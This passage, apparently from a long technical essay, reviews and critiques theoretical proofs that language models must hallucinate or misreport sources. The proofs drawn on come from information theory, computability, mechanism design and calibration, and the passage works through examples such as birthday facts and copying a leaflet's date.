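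Collisions seem to be extremely rare in ordinary text. Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other web pages and collections of computer code, and compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion in all. They found no collisions in any model they tested. In the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the closest two states were 0.62 apart, and only a distance below 0.000001 would have counted as a collision. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion resulting pairs in each of two small models, again without finding a collision. Storing the weights of several models at low precision did not produce any either.

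Someone can even reconstruct the prompt from the states. The method from Nikolaou and colleagues needs the states at every position in one layer. It tries tokens for the first position until one produces the right state, then keeps that token and moves to the second. On GPT-2 Small, an old model with 124 million weights, the method recovered every token of 100 prompts, taking about 28 seconds per prompt. Each prompt was 20 tokens long, and a tenth of the prompts consisted of random tokens. Recovering a prompt from the last state alone should also be possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave finding an efficient method to future work.

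Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a different search method on ten-token prompts with the same model. It recovered 66.9 per cent of the prompts exactly with its standard settings and 97.5 per cent with a longer and wider search. The original method, run on 100 of these prompts, recovered all of them. The new method therefore failed because of its search, and the hidden states did contain the information.

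But information that a model retains need not appear in what it writes. Two hidden states can differ and still make the same token most probable. A model that replies "yes" to every question may have a different state for each one, but a reader couldn't tell from the replies which question was asked. Similarly, when a leading model misreports a text in its prompt, it has probably retained the information but failed to use it correctly.

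### What a short summary has to lose

Summaries lose information by design. Arda and Yener (2025), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization*, calculate how much they must lose. Classical rate-distortion theory describes the trade-off between the size of a compressed file and the errors in the picture or sound reconstructed from it. Nobody reconstructs the original text from a summary, so Arda and Yener compare the summary itself with the text.

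Their framework has two main quantities. The rate, R, is the maximum length of the summary as a fraction of the length of the text. The distortion, d(s,t), is a number that expresses how badly the summary s represents the text t, and it is zero for a perfect summary. The researcher chooses how to measure it. For any average distortion D, the summariser rate-distortion function is

R_S(D) = min I(S;T | length of T) / L̄,

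where L̄ is the average length of the texts and the minimum is over all ways of choosing summaries whose average distortion is at most D. The theorem is that any summariser with an average distortion of at most D must have a rate of at least R_S(D). (There is a small allowance if some summaries are shorter than the limit.) The reason is again a matter of counting. There are only so many strings of a given length, so a short summary can't distinguish many texts.

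Arda and Yener illustrate this with four equally likely texts, each four symbols long, and four permitted summaries. The table gives the distortion for each combination.

| Summary | Text 0000 | Text 0001 | Text 0011 | Text 0111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 00 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 111 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

If summaries can have only one symbol (a rate of 0.25), the best choice is "0" for the first text and "1" for the others. The distortions are then 0, 0, 1 and 2, which average 0.75. With two symbols, the program can use "00" for the last two texts, and the average drops to 0.25. With three symbols, every text can have its perfect summary.

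The theorem gives a lower limit for this last case. With zero distortion, each text has its own summary, so the summary contains the 2 bits needed to identify the text. Dividing by the text length of 4 gives R_S(0) = 0.5. The real summariser needs a rate of 0.75, because the only perfect summary of 0111 has three symbols. The bound is valid, but no summariser in this example reaches it.

The theorem's implications for fidelity depend on what counts as distortion. Arda and Yener also show that the bound drops to zero once D reaches the average distortion of the best fixed summary, meaning one that is the same for every text of a given length. If distortion counts only statements that the text does not support, an empty summary has zero distortion for every text because it makes no statements. The bound is then zero for every D, and the theorem rules out nothing. If distortion also counts omissions,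 an empty summary has high distortion, and a very short summary must have some.

A short summary therefore has to omit things, but it doesn't have to misstate them. If a medical report has ten findings, each equally likely to be positive or negative, and a summary has room for three, it can report three correctly and leave out the other seven. The writer would have to guess only if the summary had to give all ten, and would then get all of the other seven right about once in 128 attempts. Similarly, if there is no room for "perhaps £80,000", the summary can leave out the cost rather than just the "perhaps".

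A summary that uses this freedom to keep only easy statements may omit the most important one. The theorem rules this out only if the distortion measure gives that statement enough weight. For real texts, Arda and Yener use the squared distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. This distance doesn't show whether a summary left out a fact or got it wrong. Experiments are needed to measure how often models misstate their sources.

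### Summaries of summaries

Some systems can't store all the text they process, so they keep a running summary, which the model rewrites after each new passage using only the old summary and that passage. By the data-processing inequality, the model can't recover a detail lost at one step unless the detail appears in a later passage or the model has it from another source.

*MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) analyses how losses add up when a summary is updated repeatedly. It defines loss as the information about a target that the full history contains and the summary does not. The target could be the answers to questions that someone will ask at the end. If each update loses at most ε bits, the total loss after t updates is at most tε. For example, twenty updates that each lose at most 0.1 bits lose at most 2 bits in total. The result assumes that the summariser has no access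 to the answers and that new passages depend on the past only through the target and the system's actions.

This is an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that losses must grow. Jeong and colleagues show that the loss can stay at zero if the summary has enough room to record everything relevant to the target. If the summary is too short for that, the loss has a lower limit. A summary of at most K tokens from a vocabulary of size V contains at most K log₂ V + 1 bits, so 500 tokens at 17 bits each can hold about 8,500 bits. If the history contains 10,000 relevant bits, the summary must lose about 1,500 of them. Readable prose would lose more, because the calculation allows any string of tokens, including nonsense.

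A shortage of space can thus force omissions, but in this analysis the risk of invented details comes from spare space and a reward that ignores how it is filled. If training rewards a summary only for helping to predict the target, and the useful information takes up a small part of the available space, the model can fill the rest with plausible inventions without lowering its score. Jeong and colleagues therefore add a reward for summaries that share more information with the previous summary and the new passage.

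### How much text the weights can hold

Recall is much more limited, because training compresses a huge collection of text into a fixed number of weights. The counting argument for state-space models also applies to recall.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, measured how much a transformer can store. They trained models on random data, which has no patterns to learn, so a model could predict it only by memorising it. As they increased the amount of data, memorisation levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. The largest models in the study had about 1.5 billion weights.

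If the same figure holds for the version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, the model can store about 250 billion bits. Its training text has about 15 trillion tokens, so even at one bit per token, the text would need about sixty times that capacity. This conclusion doesn't depend much on the measurement, because a weight stored in 16 bits can't hold more than 16 bits of information. That limits the model to 1.1 trillion bits, less than a tenth of what the text would need. No model of this size could reproduce all of its training text, unless the text were far more repetitive than it seems to be.

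But a limit on the whole collection does not limit any particular text. A novel of 100,000 tokens takes at most 1.7 million bits at 17 bits per token. A model with a capacity of 250 billion bits could store nearly 150,000 such novels if it stored nothing else.

In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) tested models whose weights are public. Even the largest models had not memorised most of the books in the study, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter novel and of *1984*. Given only the opening words of the Harry Potter novel, it could produce nearly the entire book. The capacity limit therefore proves that a model can't recall all of its training texts, but not which ones it will fail to recall. The limit also doesn't force the model to invent the missing text, since it could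 output "I don't remember" instead.

### Combining knowledge as an auction

Even if a model has all the information it needs, different parts may hold different pieces. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, offers three proofs that combining these pieces involves an unavoidable trade-off. The first proof treats the model's components, such as its attention heads, as bidders in an auction. Each component has private knowledge and submits a report. A rule then selects an answer and assigns each component a payment, which may be positive or negative. Karpowicz suggests that in a real model the payments might correspond to penalties in training or to shares of attention.

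An ideal system would have four properties:

| Property | Requirement in the auction |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Each component does best by reporting its knowledge honestly, whatever the others report |
| Conservation of information | The payments add up to zero |
| Participation | No component with relevant knowledge loses by taking part |
| Optimality | The answer is the best one that the available knowledge supports |

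Karpowicz defines hallucination as a violation of these ideals in which the combined answer receives more confidence than the components supplied, so a true answer can count as a hallucination.

The first theorem assumes that the components' knowledge is independent and that the value they place on answers changes smoothly with what they know. It applies when knowledge is "contested", which roughly means that all the components hold the same relevant fact. The proof uses a standard result about auctions. For honesty to always be each bidder's best policy, the payments must follow a particular formula, and each bidder's payment can be adjusted only by an amount that doesn't depend on that bidder's own report. These adjustable amounts must cover the total credit the system owes its components.

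With two components, the total credit must therefore be the sum of one amount that depends only on the first report and one that depends only on the second. For any such sum, the credit when both components report plus the credit when neither does must equal the credit when only the first reports plus the credit when only the second does. Suppose, for simplicity, that the credit equals the number of facts in the answer:

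| Components that report | Both know the same fact | Each knows a different fact |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first | 1 | 1 |
| Only the second | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 2 |

When the components hold different facts, 2 + 0 equals 1 + 1 and the payments can balance. When both hold the same fact, 1 + 0 does not equal 1 + 1, so no choice of payments will balance in every case. With more components, the problem arises when all of them share a fact. The theorem therefore applies even when two components hold the same date for a bridge, which most people would not call contested knowledge.

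Karpowicz acknowledges the limits of this result. The proof does not use the participation property. It also requires the strictest standard of honesty, and the payments can balance if honesty only has to be the best policy on average. Most importantly for fidelity, the conflict disappears if one possible answer contains all the relevant truth. That answer is then best whatever the components report, so their reports no longer affect one another's value.

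The second proof replaces the auction with forecasts. Each component gives a probability for every possible next token, and the model takes a weighted average. A forecast's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the token that occurs. The proof compares the average penalty of the individual forecasts with the penalty of the combined one. Suppose two components with equal weight give this token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their penalties are 0.15 and 3.32 bits, which average 1.74. The combined probability is 0.5, with a penalty of 1 bit. Karpowicz describes the difference of 0.74 bits as excess confidence. But the combined forecast is more cautious than the first component's, and the difference would exist even if the model then wrote the correct token.

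The third proof concerns a simplified transformer with one layer, which adds up its components' scores for each token and converts the totals into probabilities. The penalties never balance in this model, whether or not the components disagree. In Karpowicz's worked example, a tiny model correctly predicts "fox" after "The quick brown", yet the imbalance remains. Treating two components as one changes the size of the imbalance but not the model's output. Karpowicz therefore describes the imbalance as a product of the bookkeeping, and accepts that the three theorems don't prove that every model or every query must fail.

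None of the three proofs rules out a model reporting a single source faithfully. If someone asks what date the leaflet gives for the bridge, "4 May 1932" gives all the relevant information, so the conflict in the auction disappears. The other two proofs measure an imbalance that can exist even when the model copies the date correctly.

A long source and a short answer are a harder case, because there may be no answer that states everything relevant, and the auction theorem can then apply. But a system could give up the zero balance and keep the other three properties. Optimality would still restrict it to answers that the available knowledge supports. In Karpowicz's model, that knowledge includes both the prompt and true facts from training, so the answer might add that the bridge is made of steel. Excluding such additions would require defining the relevant truth as what the leaflet says.

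## Does computability theory prove that every language model must err?

The best-known proof that language models must hallucinate comes from computability theory, the study of what programs could do with unlimited time and memory. The proof applies to every model that a computer can run, regardless of its memory or architecture, and even to a program that only copies its input.

### Models and truths as functions

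A function is computable if some program can produce its output for every input. Xu and colleagues treat a trained model as a computable function that takes one string of text and returns another, and they assume that it always stops. The "ground truth" is a second function, f, which gives the only correct output for each input. Training can use any finite number of examples, each pairing an input with its correct output, and each new example may change the model. A model hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of training, it disagrees with f on at least one input.

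Xu and colleagues prove three theorems showing that no training procedure can learn every computable truth perfectly. The first is that for any list of models a program can generate, there is a computable truth on which every model in the list errs at least once, at every stage of training. This covers all current models, because they run in polynomial time (the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length) and such a list can include every polynomial-time function. The second theorem strengthens "at least once" to "on infinitely many inputs". The third is that for every computable model, there is some computable truth on which it errs infinitely often.

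### The diagonal construction

The proofs use diagonalisation, a way of building something that differs from every item on a list. It has to differ from the first item in the first place, from the second item in the second place, and so on. Suppose three models answer three questions as follows:

| | Is 7 prime? | Is 8 prime? | Is 9 prime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | **no** | no |
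| Model 3 | no | no | **no** |
| Constructed truth | no | yes | yes |

The last row reverses the bold answers on the diagonal. Model 1 therefore disagrees with the constructed truth on the first question, Model 2 on the second and Model 3 on the third. By ordinary arithmetic, Model 2 answered every question correctly. It counts as hallucinating only because the constructed truth defines 8 and 9 as prime and 7 as not prime.

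The full proof does the same with infinite lists of models and prompts. Since answers can be any text, it picks a string that differs from the model's answer instead of reversing it. Each stage of a model's training has its own row. Training examples give the model some of the correct answers, but the construction can allow for this by fixing those answers one prompt at a time. When it reaches a given row, the model in that row has been trained only on earlier prompts, so the correct answer to the next prompt has not been fixed yet.

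To produce infinitely many errors, the construction makes the correct answer to each prompt differ from the answers of all the models up to that row. In the table, the correct answer to the third question can then be neither "yes" nor "no", because the three models have given both. On the endless list, the first model is wrong about every prompt, and the thousandth is wrong about every prompt from the thousandth onwards. Each model is therefore right about at most a finite number of prompts.

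The third theorem follows because a single model is a list with one entry. It also covers combinations of models, such as a majority vote, since a combination is itself a computable function. But the truth on which the combination errs may differ from the one on which its members err.

### What the proof depends on

The construction sets the truth after the models' answers are fixed. If a computable truth is set first, some program computes it, and that program counts as an error-free model under the definition Xu and colleagues use. Their theorems therefore show only that no single model is right about every possible truth, and can't show that any particular computable task is beyond all models.

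The proof also requires the model to answer. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that a model may decline any number of questions before it answers one. Once it answers a question that was not in its training data, some possible truth would make that answer wrong. This conclusion is very weak because it holds for any answer, including a correct one.

Finally, the proof requires an unlimited number of possible prompts. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, objects that real inputs and outputs have limited length, so there are finitely many of them, and a model trained on them all could in theory avoid every error. This holds only in principle, because with a window of 100,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, the number of possible prompts has more than 500,000 digits, and nobody could build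 a table that large. Still, when prompts are limited, some possible model gives every correct answer, whatever those answers are, although any given model would err under some other set of correct answers.

### Why the theorems do not cover copying

Copying doesn't need a table, because a program of a few lines can return text of any length that appears between two markers. The third theorem still applies to this program. For example, if the correct output were always the text in reverse, the program would be wrong on almost every input. It therefore "hallucinates" under some definition of the correct output, but it never miscopies a source.

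The diagonal construction fails if the correct answer must be faithful to a source. If a model correctly copies "4 May 1932" from the Ostrey leaflet, the construction can make it wrong only by defining some other date as the correct copy. The same is true of summaries and paraphrases, because a standard that accepts all faithful outputs cannot reject a faithful output from the model.

The tasks that Xu and colleagues identify as prone to hallucination are far harder than copying. One is to list every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet, which means more than a million strings when n = 20. Another is to decide whether some of the numbers in a set add up to a given total. The claim that current models must fail at this second task assumes that P ≠ NP, a conjecture about which problems computers can solve quickly. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not explain errors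 on tasks within a model's computational power. They also allow that a larger model might eliminate errors when a polynomial-time program can compute the correct answer, as it can for copying.

They also say the third theorem does not apply to models that get information about the truth from outside their training examples, for instance from a database. The construction has to change the truth while the model's answers stay the same. If the answers come from a database that reflects the truth, changing the truth changes the answers too. A source in the prompt has the same effect on questions about the source's contents.

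One of the listed problems bears on fidelity. No program can decide in every case whether one statement implies another in first-order logic, a standard formal language for statements about "all" and "some". If a faithful summary may state any logical consequence of the document, however remote, no program can check faithfulness in every case. But a careful summariser can leave out remote consequences.

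### Retrieval, intent and halting

In *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, a survey of hallucination research, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that unfaithful output in particular is inevitable. They define faithfulness as following the user's instructions. If someone asks when Joe Biden took office and whom he defeated, a model that gives only the date is unfaithful in this sense, even though its answer is true. "Report what this document says" is also an instruction, so the argument would apply to reproducing sources if it were valid.

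The argument relies on undecidable problems, for which no program can give the right yes-or-no answer in every case. The halting problem asks whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. The acceptance problem asks whether it will stop and answer yes ("accept"). Nobody disputes that both are undecidable. Li and colleagues argue that an ideal model would have to understand every query, know the limits of its knowledge and pick the best response, and that undecidability rules out all three. Much of the argument comes from *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This* (Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla, 2024).

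Banerjee and colleagues begin with retrieval, which means finding one item in a large body of data. They represent a retrieval system as a program that should accept only the correct item. They then suppose that a tool could determine, for any program and any item, whether the program accepts only that item. They argue that such a tool would solve the acceptance problem, which no program can solve. This step fails as written, because a program that accepts everything accepts the item but does not accept only that item. The step is easy to repair by first altering the program so that it rejects everything else, so they are right that no such tool can exist.

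Banerjee and colleagues move from "no program can check every retrieval system" to "every retrieval system sometimes fails", which does not follow. No tool can determine, for every possible program, whether it copies its input correctly, yet correct copying programs exist. Similarly, a word processor's search function finds every occurrence of a phrase in a document, although no tool could correctly judge all possible search functions. Banerjee and colleagues also let the body of data grow to infinity, whereas a real source is finite.

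Banerjee and colleagues repeat the argument for intent, with possible meanings in place of items. Li and colleagues use a slightly different version, in which they imagine an ideal model and a tool that can determine whether this model has understood a prompt. They claim that the tool would solve the acceptance problem for every program, but nothing in their construction connects an arbitrary program's behaviour with the ideal model's understanding of a prompt, so there is no contradiction. Some prompts are ambiguous, such as Banerjee and colleagues' example "What is the meaning of lead?", which could be about the metal or about leadership, but a model that cannot tell which is meant can ask.

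The argument from halting starts with a proof that a transformer can simulate any program, so no tool can predict, for every transformer and prompt, whether the output will ever end. But such a simulation needs unlimited memory, and a real model has a finite context window and usually a cap on output length. The rest of the argument does not follow even for an idealised model. Banerjee and colleagues reason that a model that cannot predict its own output can produce anything, including hallucinations. But a copying program doesn't predict its output either, and it copies correctly. Random sampling can produce almost any text, but always choosing the most probable token avoids this.

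Li and colleagues also argue that a model cannot find the most probable response because it would have to compare infinitely many. But the probabilities of all the responses add up to at most 1. If one response has a probability of 0.6, no other can have more than 0.4, so the model doesn't need to check the rest.

Banerjee and colleagues also argue that fact-checking cannot remove every error. They compare a model's output with that of an ideal model and count any difference, even of a single character, as a hallucination, so a faithful paraphrase could count as one. Their checker receives both models as programs, so it could run the ideal model and print its answer, which would remove every difference in one step.

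Both works also appeal to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor disprovable. But a model can correctly report that a statement is one of these. Suzuki and colleagues give the example of the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. A model asked whether it is true can acceptably answer that the usual axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove it.

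### Making errors rare

Suzuki and colleagues also proved a stronger negative theorem by constructing one truth on which every computable model errs infinitely often. In the third theorem of Xu and colleagues, the truth on which a model errs may differ from model to model. Suzuki and colleagues list all computable functions from text to text and define the correct output for prompt number i as the first string that none of the first i functions produces for that prompt.

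No program can compute the truth used in the theorem, because that program would be a model that never erred, which the theorem rules out. That truth therefore cannot be the correct output of copying, or of any other task that a program can perform on every input.

Their positive theorem concerns how likely errors are. It states that some training procedure can push the probability of a hallucination below any chosen level, whatever the truth is and whatever prompts people tend to send. The theorem makes these assumptions:

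- The training prompts are independent random draws from the same distribution as the prompts that users will send.
- Every answer in the training data is acceptable. (Suzuki and colleagues note that it would essentially be enough for the most frequent answer to each prompt to be acceptable.)
- There are enough examples. To know in advance how many are enough, the designer also needs some information about prompt length, such as that at least 99.5 per cent of prompts have ten characters or fewer.

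Without the information about length, the error rate still eventually falls below the chosen level, but nobody can say beforehand how much data this will take.

The proof uses rote memorisation. The program stores every training prompt with its answer, repeats the stored answer when given the same prompt, and returns an empty string for any other prompt. There are only finitely many short prompts, so with enough examples the program will almost certainly have stored nearly all the ones that people send. It still fails on infinitely many others, as the negative theorem requires, but users rarely send those.

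The proof depends on an enormous amount of data. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 2 × 10¹⁴ strings of up to ten characters. If 99.5 per cent of prompts are this short, the proof's calculation requires about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ examples to be 99 per cent sure of a hallucination rate below 1 per cent. That is roughly 100,000 times the number of tokens in Llama 3's training data.

A better procedure would not avoid this. Suzuki and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed also grows exponentially with prompt length. With too few examples, any procedure will have an average hallucination rate of at least one half for some choice of correct answers and some distribution of prompts. This is because the theorem makes no assumption about how the answers to different prompts are related, so examples give no information about the answers to new prompts.

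A model can copy texts it has never seen if it learns the single rule that answers every copying prompt. The memorising program would return an empty string when given a new contract to copy. The positive theorem therefore offers little reassurance to anyone who wants a model to report new documents, and Suzuki and colleagues do not recommend the procedure for practical use. They offer the theorem as a rebuttal, arguing that if hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the data or the algorithms are responsible, because the diagonal argument holds even when errors are arbitrarily rare. Whether a realistic amount of data leaves a minimum error rate is a separate, statistical question.

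### How much can a system answer without error?

A system that always abstains never errs, so the harder question is how much a system can answer without erring. *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) studies systems that respond to yes-or-no questions with "yes", "no" or "abstain". A hallucination is a wrong "yes" or "no". A system is sound if it never hallucinates, and it covers a set of questions if it answers "yes" or "no" to all of them.

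Suppose the system receives the text of a program and has to say whether the program prints "yes" when it runs on its own text. The system may abstain if the program prints something else or never stops, but we want a correct answer for every program that prints either "yes" or "no". No system that always responds can manage this. To see why, write a program P that passes its input to the system, prints "no" if the system answers "yes", and prints "yes" if the system answers "no" or abstains. Then run P on its own text:

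| The system's response about P | What P prints | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "yes" | "no" | The system is wrong |
| "no" | "yes" | The system is wrong |
| "abstain" | "yes" | The system is not wrong, but it has missed a question it had to answer |

Imamura states the limit in a general form, using two sets of questions, one where the correct answer is always "yes" and one where it is always "no". The sets are computably inseparable if no program that always stops can accept every question in the first set and reject every question in the second. A sound system that answered every question in both sets would do exactly this, so no such system exists for computably inseparable sets. Imamura presents this as a consequence of classical results and claims no new theorem of computability theory.

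This result comes closer than any other in computability theory to a limit on fidelity, because the source can be in the prompt and can settle every question in the two sets. Imamura's main example is a consistent set of axioms to which Gödel's theorem applies. One such set is Robinson arithmetic, a simple theory of the whole numbers with only seven axioms. Some statements follow from the axioms, others contradict them, and the rest do neither. A system that always finishes cannot answer "yes" to every statement that follows from the axioms and "no" to every statement that contradicts them, even if it may abstain on the rest.

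The difficulty arises only for statements that a reader could not find in the source. Computability theory sets no such limit on questions about what a source explicitly says. A search can determine whether a given sentence appears in a document, so a system can answer every such question correctly without abstaining.

The limit also does not apply to some formal subjects. Presburger arithmetic, which covers addition of whole numbers but not multiplication, has a procedure that correctly answers every question. Xu and colleagues nevertheless list it as a subject on which language models are prone to hallucinate, because the time required grows doubly exponentially with the length of the question. A system could avoid those errors by abstaining whenever it ran out of time, but it would answer fewer questions.

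Imamura's theorem also doesn't show that a system must abstain often. Anyone who finds a question the system has missed can add the correct answer to a table, and this works for any finite number of questions. Other gaps will always remain, but the theorem doesn't determine how common they are among the questions people ask.

### The dispute over "inevitable"

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) draws a much stronger conclusion from the diagonal argument, that "hallucination-free LLMs are mathematically impossible". It adds that a second model could not correct every error because the theorem applies to that model too. In the same passage, it acknowledges that the proof assumes a truth outside the set of models. Given that premise, the proof shows only that no model in the set is right about every possible truth.

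Xu and colleagues told Scientific American (*AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*, 2024) that every language model has some part of the real world that it cannot learn. They reason in their paper that the formal world of functions is part of the real one. But the theorem establishes only that a function the model cannot learn exists mathematically, not that anyone will ever ask the model to compute it. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told the magazine that the proof appeared to be accurate but was too broad to explain particular errors. He noted that models also hallucinate in response to simple requests, which a theorem about difficult problems does not explain.

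Xu and colleagues anticipated the objection that a single guaranteed error might be negligible, and responded with their second theorem, which guarantees infinitely many errors. But Suzuki and colleagues' positive theorem shows that infinitely many errors can still have a tiny probability.

Bowen Xu rejects the original proof for further reasons. The proof counts every error as hallucination, including errors that arise only because an adversary has set the standard. It also allows one correct answer per prompt, although many sentences can express the same meaning and "I don't know" is not simply a wrong answer. Xu still considers hallucination inevitable, but on different grounds. In an "open world", space, time and the range of tasks have no limits. Unlike in a "closed world", the training data may not adequately represent what the model will encounter later, because the future may not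 resemble the past. For example, Bertrand Russell's turkey, fed at the same hour every day, expects food on the day of its slaughter.

On this view, there are two kinds of hallucination. False memorisation contradicts something in the training data, and developers can correct it in principle because the data are finite. (A model with a fixed number of weights may still lack room for all of them.) False generalisation occurs when a model extends what it has learned to a new case and gets it wrong. Bowen Xu argues that this kind is unavoidable because more data cannot guarantee that past patterns will continue, and a program trained to detect errors would also have to generalise. Xu also rejects always abstaining as a solution, because people want more than a database. For example, a model that knows that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself should be able to work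 out 1 × 2.

This is a philosophical argument about induction, not a theorem, and it is most persuasive for questions about the world. When the source is in the prompt, the model doesn't have to predict new facts. It still has to apply its reading skills to a new document, and it may misread an unfamiliar phrase. But a method with no guarantee of working on new cases won't necessarily fail on them. The program that returns the text between two markers, for example, will correctly copy documents that people write next year.

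## Does learning from examples force a model to invent facts?

The computability proofs guarantee errors somewhere, but they give no error rate. Statistical learning theory addresses how often a model must err on ordinary facts, such as birthdays, when it learns from a limited number of examples. Its best-known result sets a minimum error rate for calibrated models, whose probabilities match how often things happen.

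### Calibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30 per cent of the days for which she forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. A forecaster can be calibrated without being skilful, for example by giving the yearly average every day, but such forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) applies this idea to the facts in a model's output. Suppose we run a model many times without a prompt, note the factual statement in each text, and group the statements that the model produces equally often. The model is calibrated if each group, taken as a whole, is as common in real text as in the model's output. Kalai and Vempala use facts instead of tokens because one fact can be worded in many ways. Old trigram models, which predict each word from the previous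 two, are well calibrated for words but write mostly gibberish.

A model that only repeated true statements from its training data would never produce a false statement, but it would not be calibrated. Suppose a fifth of the facts in new text are missing from the training data. The model would give these facts a total probability of 0 instead of the correct 0.2, so its miscalibration would be 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

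Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, discourages this kind of repetition. The penalty for each piece of text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so the penalty is infinite if the model gave zero probability to something that occurs. To predict well, the model has to leave some probability for facts it has never seen.

### Facts that appear once

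How much probability a model should leave for unseen facts depends on how many facts the training data lack. We can estimate this from the facts that appear only once. Suppose the data contain ten statements about birthdays: three about Ana, three about Ben, two about Cara, one about Dev and one about Eve. If we remove one statement about Ana, the other nine still include her birthday. If we remove the statement about Dev or the one about Eve, the other nine don't include that person's birthday. Since two of the ten statements give a birthday found nowhere else in the data, we should expect about a fifth of further statements to be about someone new.

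This is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. It works for any distribution of facts if the examples are independent draws from it. Ten examples are far too few for a reliable estimate, but with n examples the likely error is roughly proportional to 1/√n. The estimate is based on statements rather than people, so Dev and Eve contribute only a fifth, their share of the data, even though they are two of the five people.

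Suppose a model learns from 100 million statements about birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people who appear only once. About a fifth of new statements will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen, and a calibrated model has to make about a fifth of its own birthday statements about such people. It cannot work out their birthdays, and each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one (ignoring leap years). Just under a fifth of its birthday statements will therefore be false.

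The model does not have to get Dev's birthday wrong. The facts that appear once are only used to estimate how many facts never appear. Kalai and Vempala show this with a simple program that memorises every fact in its training data and makes random statements about the rest at a rate set by that estimate. With high probability, the program is almost perfectly calibrated and its hallucination rate is no higher than the share of facts that appear once, so nobody can prove a much higher minimum. All its errors concern facts it never saw. The bound therefore gives no reason to think that a model must misreport a document it has read only once.

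Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound states that, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

hallucination rate ≥ once-seen share − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n.

The once-seen share is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of training documents, n. A hallucination is any statement, from a fixed set of plausible ones, that is not a fact. The bound rests on these assumptions:

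- The documents are independent draws from a distribution that never changes, and each contains at most one of the facts in question.
- Everything in the training data is true.
- Plausible falsehoods greatly outnumber facts.
- The facts are arbitrary, so the training data give no clue as to which of the unseen statements are true.

For birthdays, there are 364 falsehoods for every fact, so the third term in the formula is 300/364, or about 0.82. That is more than the once-seen share of 0.2, so the formula guarantees nothing. It works better for facts with many more false alternatives, such as Kalai and Vempala's main example, a sentence about who ate what for lunch, where, when and why.

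False training data would probably add errors, but Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that other departures from the assumptions might reduce them. For example, a model might hallucinate less when documents contain several facts. The bound also doesn't explain errors in arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule, or in the titles of published books and articles, which usually appear in many places. Models often invented such titles, so those errors must have had another cause, such as too little capacity in the weights.

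Kalai and Vempala say that hallucination is not inevitable. Training after pretraining can reduce it by making the model less calibrated. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

### Writing answers and judging them

In 2025, Kalai, Vempala and colleagues derived a more general bound by linking the task of writing a valid answer to the task of judging whether a given answer is valid. Any language model can be used as a judge by accepting the answers to which it gives a high enough probability. They prove that if a calibrated model often misjudges answers, it must also often produce invalid ones.

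The judging test takes a question and shows the model either a valid answer from the training distribution or a random wrong answer, with equal probability. The bound for a base model, one that has had only pretraining, is

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − max |V_c| / min |E_c| − δ.

The terms are as follows:

- err is the probability that the model's own answer to a question is wrong.
- err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the share of test items that the model misjudges. It accepts an answer if it gives that answer a probability above 1/min |E_c|.
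- |V_c| is the number of valid answers to question c, and |E_c| is the number of plausible wrong ones. The formula uses the largest |V_c| and the smallest |E_c| for any question.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the answers it accepts and the total probability of those answers in the training distribution.

The factor of 2 comes from the design of the test. Each person has 364 wrong dates, and each wrong date has a 1 in 728 chance of appearing with that person's question. The model accepts a date only if it gives that date a probability above 1 in 364, so it writes any wrong date it accepts at least twice as often as the test shows it. The model can also misjudge by rejecting valid answers. Calibration requires it to give rejected answers about the same total probability as the training text does. Each rejected answer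 has a probability of at most 1 in 364, so the few valid ones can account for very little of that total, and wrong answers must make up most of it.

Suppose the training text answers every birthday question, and the model has learned the answers to four-fifths of them. "I don't know" counts as valid, so each question has two valid answers and 364 wrong ones. The table compares three models.

| What the model does | err_iiv | δ | Lower bound on errors | Actual errors |
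|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the birthdays it has learned and guesses the rest | 0.1 | 0 | 19.5% | 19.9% |
| Gives the birthdays it has learned and otherwise abstains | 0.1 | 0.2 | None | 0% |
| Always abstains | 0.5 | 1 | None | 0% |

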